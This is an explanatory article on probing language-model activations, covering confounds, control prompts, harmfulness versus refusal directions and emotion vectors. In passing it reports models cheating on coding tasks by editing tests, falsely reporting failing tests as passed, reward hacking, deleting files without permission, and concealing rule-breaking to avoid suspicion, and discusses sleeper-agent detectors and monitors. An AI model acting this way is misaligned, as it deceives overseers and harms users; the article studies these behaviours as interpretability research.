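# Control prompts in probing studies: how to separate a represented property from its confounds

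## What probes measure and why they need controls

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers use probes on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to look for things the model's output may not reveal, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is taking a test. The method comes from computational linguistics. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

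A high score shows that the probe detects something correlated with the property. This may be the property itself or another feature of the examples, such as their length or layout. Researchers write or select control prompts to find out which.

### From activations to scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer adds its output to a running total at each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. An activation, or hidden state, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open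 model with 40 layers, each activation has 5,120 numbers.

Linear probing means choosing a direction, which is a vector w with as many entries as h. The score is w·h, the single number we get by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

One way to choose it is logistic regression. The researcher collects prompts, labels each 1 if it has the target property (the property the probe is supposed to track) and 0 if it lacks it, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations. The probe's output is

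p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of label 1. An optimiser adjusts w and the constant b until p is high on the prompts labelled 1 and low on the rest. It usually also penalises large weights, because with thousands of entries in h and perhaps a few hundred prompts, many choices of w would fit the labels perfectly. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then measures the probe on held-out prompts, which the optimiser never saw.

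The other common method needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the positive prompts, average those of the negative prompts, and subtract:

w = mean of positives − mean of negatives.

The score is again w·h. A difference of means needs few examples. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed one from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation.

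Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular, variation in the unrelated feature changes the truth score. Logistic regression adjusts w to cancel this effect, which improves classification but means w no longer matches the truth direction. The difference of means makes no such adjustment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives one formula that covers both cases, w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, Σ is the covariance of activations within a class, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the difference of means when λ is large and the adjusted direction when λ is small. Logistic regression also approaches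 the adjusted direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is plenty of data. In both cases, w reflects whatever separates the two sets of prompts, including differences the experimenter did not intend.

### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three positives score 7, 5 and 2 and two negatives score 4 and 1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

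AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it needs no threshold, but it also doesn't show whether a threshold set on one dataset will work on the next. It can fall below 0.5, the chance level, when a direction is applied to new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when a model would emit a particular marker. Four directions built from contrasting prompts all scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, although one of them had reached 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark. A score clearly below 0.5 may mean that the direction follows a feature that accompanies the property in one dataset and its absence in another.

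### Choosing the layer and the token

Most studies read the activation at the last token of the prompt. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole text. To choose a layer, researchers commonly fit a probe at every layer and keep the best. They should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on another, since the best of 40 noisy results will look better than it is. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by choosing in advance a layer about 44% of the way through each model. In a later sweep over ten depths, that layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three models.

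Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to read by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation, and they read the activations at the punctuation mark. When they used the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

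A poor choice of token position can also hide a signal. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, the last-token AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that, but averaging the score over all tokens restored the separation in the middle layers. A low score at one position is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### A perfect score from the wrong feature

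Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a prompt is a test. The positive examples are all multiple-choice exam questions, and the negative examples are ordinary chat requests, none of them multiple choice. Layout is then a confound, meaning another feature that accompanies the target property in the data and could produce the same scores.

Suppose that being a test adds a vector t of length 1 to the activation, that multiple-choice layout adds a perpendicular vector n of length 3, and that the two features always occur together in the data. The difference of means is then w = t + n. Measured from the score of a plain chat request, every exam question scores 1² + 3² = 10 and every chat request scores 0. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 5 makes no mistakes.

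A user's request that happens to include four lettered options scores 9, and the probe classifies it as a test. An exam question in free prose scores 1, and the probe classifies it as chat. When all four kinds of prompt appear in equal numbers, the AUROC drops to 0.75. Held-out prompts from the original two sources would not have revealed this problem, because the features coincide in those prompts too.

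Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found nearly this pattern in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a logistic-regression probe to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user messages of matched length. At layer 24, it classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the casual messages as evaluation. When another model rewrote user messages into benchmark templates without mentioning a test, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. It also missed all the free-form evaluation prompts, but this result deserves less weight because those prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and contain little that marks them as a test.

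A probe can separate its target classes perfectly while also measuring a confound, even if the confound doesn't coincide with the target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The mixed score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 for those that don't, so it ranks every review in the first group above every review in the second. T and the mixed score therefore both have an AUROC of 1, even on data where food and service vary independently. They rank two reviews differently only when the reviews agree about the service and disagree about the food.

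### Four things that papers call a control

The word "control" covers several procedures in this literature, and most of them would not catch the multiple-choice probe.

On some control prompts, competing explanations of what the direction tracks all predict the same score. For example, Devbunova's ordinary benchmark questions should score high and the casual messages low, whether the direction tracks tests or layout. Results on such agreement prompts confirm that the probe and the readout work, but they don't provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

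Other control prompts contain the confound without the target property, such as user messages in benchmark templates. A probe that tracks the property should score these prompts differently from one that tracks the confound, so we can use the scores to tell which one a probe tracks. Marks and Tegmark built a similar set for truth, using text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely word.

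A third procedure keeps the prompts and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced these control tasks in 2019 and called the gap between real-label and random-label accuracy selectivity. A probe that also does well on random labels is memorising. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while those trained on real labels scored at least 0.9997. A probe that detects prompt layout would also pass this test, because layout is present in the activations and predicts the unshuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting benchmark questions that leaked into training data, therefore pairs random labels with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

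Finally, researchers replace w with a random direction. Heidari and colleagues did this at every layer of six models and got AUROCs near 0.5, compared with more than 0.7 for their own direction at its best layer. They conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but the control only rules out the possibility that any direction would do. A direction that tracked the difference in style between their two test sources, WildChat and an honesty benchmark, would also beat a random one. Their matched training pairs make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

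Random directions also serve as a baseline for steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a model's activations and observes the output. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that identified deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy, but each type came from its own dataset. Steering along 5 of 20 random directions worked at least as well as steering along the differences between the types.

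| Control | Question it answers | Would a probe that tracks only layout pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which explanations agree | Does the probe score as expected where nothing is in dispute? | Yes |
| Prompts with the confound and without the target | Does the confound alone raise the score? | No |
| Randomised labels | How well can the probe fit labels that mean nothing? | Yes |
| Random directions | Would an arbitrary direction do as well? | Yes |

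### Decoding, specificity and use

A probe result can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the information can be decoded, meaning that some probe of a given type recovers the label from the activations with tolerable error. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) includes both the probe type and the error tolerance in its definition. The probe type matters because a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. When a property and its confound coincide in the data, a perfect score supports this claim equally for both. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that the word "representation" is similarly loose. If carrying information is enough, a single cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture at the same time.

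Sometimes a user only needs a property to be decodable. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector uses a direction derived from contrast pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. They argue that detection only requires the information to be present. This is reasonable while new inputs resemble the tested ones. But if the signal the detector responds to can vary independently of the danger, the user needs to know what that signal is.

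A probe's direction is specific if it tracks the target property and not another. Testing this requires comparisons that vary either the target or the confound while holding the other fixed. The probe's score should change when only the target changes and stay the same when only the confound changes. Control prompts exist mainly to supply these comparisons.

Showing that information can be decoded from a model does not show that the model uses it, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist on in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention that changes the information inside the model, to see whether the behaviour changes too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe's direction into many smaller features and deleted some of them while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct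 judged statements. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the True/False answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

The direction that best detects a property is often not the one that most strongly influences the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Marks and Tegmark measured influence on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a logistic-regression direction from statements about cities scored 0.13 and the difference of means from the same statements scored 0.77, though the two classified about equally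 well.

Steering a model's output with a direction does not show that the direction is specific to the intended property either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text that is neither true nor false. It classified truth poorly across their datasets but scored 0.70 when they used it to make the model accept false statements. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the statements they steered on, so the intervention cannot distinguish a truth direction from a likelihood direction.

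## Sorting prompts by where competing explanations agree

Before running a model, a researcher can work out which prompts can show what a probe tracks. The researcher states each explanation precisely enough to predict a score for every type of prompt in the study, then compares the predictions. Prompts on which all the predictions match are agreement prompts, and the rest are diagnostic prompts.

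The probe trained on multiple-choice exams and casual chat could be detecting either tests or the multiple-choice layout. Exam questions in free prose and user requests that happen to list four lettered options can help distinguish these explanations, because the two predict different results for both kinds of prompt.

Whether a prompt is diagnostic depends on which explanations are being compared. Suppose a colleague suggests that the probe tracks formal vocabulary. A casually worded request with four lettered options should score high if the probe tracks layout, but low if it tracks either tests or vocabulary. A low score would therefore count against layout, but the prompt can't distinguish between tests and vocabulary. Each new explanation requires sorting the prompts again.

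### Why agreement prompts cannot decide

Bayes' rule shows how much a score should change the odds between explanation A and explanation B:

odds after = odds before × P(score | A) / P(score | B).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If A and B predict the same distribution of scores for a prompt, the ratio is 1 whatever the score is, and the odds don't change, however many such prompts are added. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 1 on a huge held-out set without providing any evidence about whether it tracks tests or layout.

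The same problem comes up outside probing. Language models are more accurate on many tasks when they write out intermediate steps, and *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations. The content of the written steps may cause the improvement, the extra computation may cause it, or the reasoning may happen in internal states that the text only partly reflects. All three predict that writing out steps improves accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence for one over the others.

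Replacing the steps with meaningless filler is more informative. The gain should disappear if the content of the steps matters and remain if only the extra computation does. On some tasks, much of the gain remains. But filler also gives internal states more room to develop, so this result doesn't show whether the gain comes from the extra computation or from those states. Wang asks researchers to state in advance which result would count against which explanation, because "more computation helped" can fit almost any gain after the fact.

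### A direction that mixes two features

In the multiple-choice example, the confound's vector was longer than the target's, so the probe made obvious mistakes on new kinds of prompt. A smaller confound is easier to miss. Let u be the target's vector and v the confound's, again perpendicular, but with |u|² = 4 and |v|² = 1. We measure activations from a prompt that has neither feature. The training set contains only prompts with both features and prompts with neither, so the difference of means is

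w = (u + v) − 0 = u + v.

Because u·v = 0, the four possible kinds of prompt score as follows:

- both features: (u + v)·(u + v) = 4 + 1 = 5
- neither feature: 0
- target only: (u + v)·u = 4
- confound only: (u + v)·v = 1

Many other directions give the same training scores, 5 and 0. Any direction au + bv scores 4a + b on prompts with both features and 0 on prompts with neither, so it matches the training scores whenever 4a + b = 5. Two examples are 1.25u, whose score depends only on the target, and 5v, whose score depends only on the confound.

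| Prompt contains | Target alone (1.25u) | Confound alone (5v) | Mixture (u + v) | Type of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | Agreement |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Agreement |
| Target only | 5 | 0 | 4 | Diagnostic |
| Confound only | 0 | 5 | 1 | Diagnostic |

More data of the same two kinds would not help. The researcher can't settle the matter by inspecting w either, because u and v are unknown.

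Diagnostic prompts differ in how well they separate competing explanations. Suppose scores are normally distributed around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 1, and one confound-only prompt scores exactly 1, as the mixture predicts. That score is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely under the mixture as under the pure confound. It is only e^0.5 (about 1.6) times as likely under the mixture as under the pure target, because those two predictions are one standard deviation apart.

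A threshold would hide the mixture. With a cut-off of 2.5, halfway between the training scores of 0 and 5, the target-only prompt counts as positive and the confound-only prompt as negative, just as they would if the direction tracked only the target. The researcher has to look at the raw scores to see that the target-only prompt scores 4 rather than 5 and the confound-only prompt scores 1 rather than 0.

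The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that the features' effects on the score add up. If they do, the scores for both and neither must have the same sum as the scores for target only and confound only, as they do here (5 + 0 = 4 + 1). If the sums clearly differed, the combination would have an effect beyond the separate effects of the two features, and the predictions would need revising.

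The other assumption, that u and v are perpendicular, is harder to check. If u·v were 1 instead of 0, u alone would score 5, 0, 4 and 1, the same as the mixture in the table. A raised score on confound-only prompts can therefore come from a mixed direction or from overlap between the model's own representations. A probe used only as a detector gives the same false alarms in both cases.

### What agreement prompts are for

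Agreement prompts provide a scale for interpreting scores on the other prompts. A score of 1 on confound-only prompts is small if prompts with both the property and the confound score 5, but large if they score 1.2.

Agreement prompts also show whether the researcher is reading the signal in the right place. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a "task going badly" direction from stories about everyday tasks that go well or badly. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of their three models, the direction passed its validation checks only at the tokens that mark the boundary between turns, so they read it there. If they had read it elsewhere and tested only diagnostic prompts, a flat score would have looked like a finding. If agreement prompts don't score as expected, either the readout is broken or all the explanations are wrong, and the researcher can't yet interpret scores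 on diagnostic prompts.

Some checks that seem diagnostic are agreement prompts. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing a test. When they subtracted a large multiple of their direction from the model's activations, cheating fell from 97% to 0%. To check that the model could still do the work, they gave it a solvable version of the task, and it succeeded all 20 times.

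This is less reassuring than it seems, because on the impossible version the model had repeatedly reported failing tests as passed in 13 of 20 episodes. As the paper notes, a competent model would solve the solvable task, but so would a model that believes every test has passed, because on that task the belief ends up being true.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Earlier researchers found a single direction that controls refusal, typically by comparing the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. Many assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Researchers can't test this assumption with ordinary requests because harm and refusal usually occur together.

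The model's mistakes are the informative cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2). The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a dataset of harmless questions deliberately written with alarming words. For example, Llama3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money and how to "sever" one's employment with a company.

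They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed formatting that marks where the model's reply begins. Both positions can reflect the entire request.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, μ_RH, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, μ_AH. They then scored every new activation h by

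s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An activation with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores +0.2, which puts it with the refused harmful requests. A negative score puts it with the accepted harmless ones. The two kinds of request that define the centres are agreement prompts, and the model's mistakes are diagnostic.

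| Request | Sign if clusters follow harm | Sign if clusters follow refusal | Average at end of instruction | Average at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | + | + | Defines a centre | Defines a centre |
| Harmless, accepted | − | − | Defines a centre | Defines a centre |
| Harmful, accepted | + | − | Mostly + | Mostly − |
| Harmless, refused | − | + | Mostly − | Mostly + |

The mistakes clustered by harmfulness at the last instruction token in all three models and at nearly every layer. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by refusal, in early layers of Llama3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama2. Zhao and colleagues also tried the two tokens before the end of the instruction and all the formatting tokens after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that harmfulness predicts in all three models.

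These are averages, and individual requests overlap a good deal. The team built a classifier from the same score at the instruction token, with a somewhat broader set of harmful examples. It identified refused harmless requests as harmless 100% of the time in Llama2, 79% in Llama3 and 92% in Qwen2. It identified accepted harmful requests as harmful less often, at 94%, 59% and 55% respectively. The evidence that the instruction token reflects harmfulness is therefore strong in Llama2, but in the other two models it comes mainly from the refused harmless requests. The classifier's threshold is zero, which may not be where the clusters divide.

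Using XSTest introduces a third possible explanation, that the scores follow alarming words. The scores at the end of the instruction contradict this, because the refused harmless requests contain such words and still score as harmless. At the end of the prompt, alarming words and refusal both predict high scores for these requests, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. The accepted harmful requests could, but only if they contain as many alarming words as the refused ones. We can't assume they do, because they came partly from a different benchmark.

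### Reply inversion

Researchers can also use steering to test predictions about what the model does when they change its activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the cluster centres at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama2 and Qwen2.

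These refusals don't show what the directions represent, because a model will refuse whether it has come to represent the request as harmful or has simply been pushed towards words of refusal. Telling these effects apart required a task on which they lead to different answers.

They appended a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Making the request seem more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while making the model more inclined to refuse should leave it at "No".

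In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction increasingly changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" unchanged. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in Llama3 and with other wordings of the question, although the wording had to be adapted to each model because small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

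The comparison is weaker because the two directions differed in where they were added as well as in content. The harmfulness direction was added only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction was added to the whole input because it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. A further experiment partly fixes this by computing directions from harmful and harmless requests at several positions and adding all of them to the same tokens, those before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama3. Still, a direction could change fewer answers in this test because it has little effect at those tokens for reasons other than its content.

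Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) explains. In four newer models, activations just before the reply begins vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than in the body of the request. Moral content is readable in the body of the request and the decision to refuse is readable just before the reply, so the model's design makes near-perpendicular directions likely whatever they represent.

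Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) found the same structure of harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, another open model. Refusal responded to a single harm direction but hardly to the wider moral content used in the model's moral judgments. In a Llama model, refusal did depend on that wider content, so what refusal depends on may differ between models.

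"Harmfulness" may also be too simple a label for the direction at the instruction token. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category of risk in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with other refusal directions. Subtracting the hate direction made the model judge every request in that category harmless, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the same requests. A single direction for all harm and a set of narrower ones are competing explanations too, and a prompt set that mixes all the categories would not separate them.

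### Emotions and situations

Prompts are harder to sort when the competing explanations are loose. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who feel them. Adding these emotion vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour, including how often it reward hacked, or satisfied the test for a task without doing the task. The paper concludes that the model has "functional emotions", internal representations that make it act as a person with the corresponding emotion might, whether or not it feels anything.

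In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the model instead represents its situation: how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, how many options remain and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories would pick up the situations. For example, an apparent desperation vector could represent an agent running out of options.

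On this view, most of the evidence for functional emotions consists of results that competing explanations both predict. The "desperate" vector is active when a user has lost a job and received an eviction notice, but this message describes both a feeling and a situation with few ways out. The "blissful" vector correlates at 0.71 with how much the model prefers an activity, and adding the vector raises the preference, which would also happen if the vector represented pleasant circumstances. Anthropic's summary of the research describes representations that link "emotion-triggering contexts to corresponding behaviors", which could be true whether the vectors represent emotions or circumstances.

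Replicating a result that both hypotheses predict doesn't help decide between them. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training. The main axis again correlated with human ratings of how pleasant emotions are, at 0.72 compared with 0.81 in the original. Both hypotheses predict this, because pleasant emotions accompany pleasant situations. The study does count against a cruder explanation, that the vectors track emotion words. When a text contained the word for a vector's emotion, the vector's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

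Peiris finds more informative cases in Anthropic's April 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, researchers cut off coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and then let it continue. Adding the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Adding vectors for frustration and paranoia, or for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", made them less common. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act and negative ones push it to stop and think. Peiris argues that paranoia and perfectionism are different kinds of thing, and that their shared effect makes more sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

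In another case, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" vector rose while it struggled, fell when it settled on a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors increased as it presented its final, incorrect proof. Both hypotheses can accommodate this episode. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof anomalous for functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing, but this is unconvincing because people are often satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe to be correct.

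Peiris's comparison across episodes is stronger. Negative emotions seem to protect against destructive actions, yet desperation precedes reward hacking. Someone who believes in functional emotions can reply that different emotions have different effects, and Peiris objects that this makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. But her own hypothesis is also hard to falsify, because someone can always name a suitable situation afterwards unless the relevant situations are listed in advance, with a prediction of what the model will do in each.

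### A test on episodes of concealment

Peiris does make one prediction in advance. Anthropic describes two sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model accidentally found the answer to its task, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The published analysis uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and a second tool that describes activations in words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the report gives no scores for the emotion vectors.

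The proposed test is to compute those scores for the same sessions. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, whatever matters for concealment lies outside the space that the emotion vectors cover. If the emotion vectors change along with the concealment features, the emotional reading remains possible. One session also allows a comparison between phases, because the verbal descriptions express excitement while the model plans its workaround, then become purely strategic during the cover-up. Peiris predicts that the emotion vectors will track the excitement and then go flat.

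She also suggests calculating the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which would need no new sessions. Anthropic did this for a feature representing unsafe code and found that even the closest emotion vectors, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine of only 0.13 with it. Third, she proposes running the autoencoder on the episodes of failure and reward hacking. If features for hacking become active before or as the desperation vector rises, she would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. She notes that Anthropic may already have these results.

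The concealment test would be useful to anyone who wants to catch dangerous behaviour by monitoring emotion vectors, since flat scores would mean that the monitor misses it. The test is less decisive about the underlying mechanism. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that emotions drive everything the model does, so flat scores during a cover-up would limit their claim without refuting it. Active scores would not refute Peiris either, because people also write about cover-ups in the language of fear and guilt. For the test to separate the hypotheses, Peiris would have to explain why this particular situation should produce flat scores.

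### Later evidence on what drives the behaviour

Two experiments from later in 2026 bear on the dispute, though neither is the test that Peiris proposed. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared messages sent to a model stuck on a coding task. Two of the messages performed the same speech acts, including permission to give up, but one was in the first person and the other impersonal. Both messages shifted seven of eight emotion probes in the same direction, but the model gave up in 36% of cases after the first-person message and 14% after the impersonal one.

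If the state that the probes measure determined the behaviour, similar states should have led to similar rates of it. The situations did differ, since only one message came from an identifiable speaker, so the result fits Peiris's explanation better. The evidence is modest, because two shifts in the same direction may differ in size, and because the probes were derived from stories and may not work properly on code.

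The experiment by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their stories about tasks going badly avoided emotional words, and their direction contained both emotional and non-emotional components. They split this direction into a "mood" part, which is a combination of 53 emotion directions, and a "task" part perpendicular to all 53. The mood part made up 34% of the squared length and the task part 66%. They rescaled the two parts to equal length and subtracted each from Qwen's activations during the impossible coding task.

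| Direction subtracted | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Whole direction | 39% |
| Mood part | 33% |
| Task part | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

Under steering, the mood part mattered much more than the task part. The opposite might be expected if the situation drives cheating and emotion is only a correlate. Without steering, the two parts distinguished runs that cheated from runs that didn't almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.80 for mood and 0.75 for task, so only the steering result favours one over the other.

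The split between the "mood" part and the task part is also imperfect. Peiris's original objection applies to the 53 emotion directions, which may contain whatever situations tend to accompany the emotions. A representation of having no way out could therefore be mostly in the "mood" part. The task part is what remains after removing the emotion directions, and it may include material unrelated to the task, which would dilute its effect once rescaled. Nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, lowered cheating by 14 percentage points, so the reductions from the task-related directions are not clearly specific either. The doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack.

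*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) suggests a way to make the emotional hypothesis more precise. In animals, emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds that the vectors in Claude alter output without this reorganisation. If "functional emotion" includes these effects, the hypothesis makes predictions that need not hold if the vectors represent the situation instead. If it means only that emotion vectors influence behaviour, Peiris predicts the same influence wherever a character's emotion fits the situation. Researchers will then need cases in which it doesn't fit, such as a calm character with no options left or a desperate one with several.

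## Checking a prompt set for confounds

Researchers can sort prompts only by the explanations they have thought of. The classes may also differ in other ways, and a probe can use any of those differences. Researchers can find many of these differences in the text and labels before running the studied model.

### Candidate confounds

| Candidate | Simple way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Length | Tokens or characters per prompt |
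| Format | Counts of answer options, line breaks, digits and punctuation |
| Source dataset | Number of prompts for each combination of source and label |
| Topic | Topic labels from a person or another model |
| Vocabulary | Frequency of each word in each class |
| Sentiment | Scores from a sentiment classifier |
| Likelihood | Average log-probability per token under a different language model |

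The quickest way to check a numerical feature such as length is to compute its AUROC as if it were a probe's score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for XSTest, which pairs alarming but harmless questions with harmful ones. Length had an AUROC of 0.508, near chance, so it can't explain a probe's success there.

A table of counts is enough to check whether the source of the prompts is confounded with the property being studied. Sahoo and colleagues took all 250 of their deductive questions from the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, all 250 inductive questions from ARC-Challenge and all 250 abductive questions from αNLI. Six of the nine combinations of source and reasoning type are empty, so no analysis of these prompts alone can separate the effects of source and reasoning type.

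Confounds can also come from the way researchers produce their prompts. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) made buggy programs by changing one operator or number in correct ones. The software that made the change also reformatted the code, while the correct programs kept their original layout. A classifier given only features such as line length and comment count separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.638. When Weon and Kang reformatted every program the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.500. Similarly, if a language model rewrites the prompts in one class, it should rewrite those in the other class too.

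### Training a text-only baseline

Checking features one at a time misses combinations of features and any feature not on the list. A text-only baseline covers more, using a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but with only the text as input. The usual version counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to these weighted counts.

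It helps to try several kinds of input. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about authorship, uses four: short character sequences, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the tokens' vectors before the first layer.

The baseline should use the same training and test split as the probe, and the split must keep matched prompts together. Each correct program in Weon and Kang's data had a buggy twin with almost the same layout and the opposite label. When the split separated twins, the classifier gave the test twin its partner's label, which was always wrong. The AUROC fell to 0.398, and returned to 0.500 when twins stayed together. A text-only AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the split.

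*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It reports these accuracies for sorting descriptions into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Text-only baseline (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beats chance by almost 54 percentage points but beats the words by only 9.

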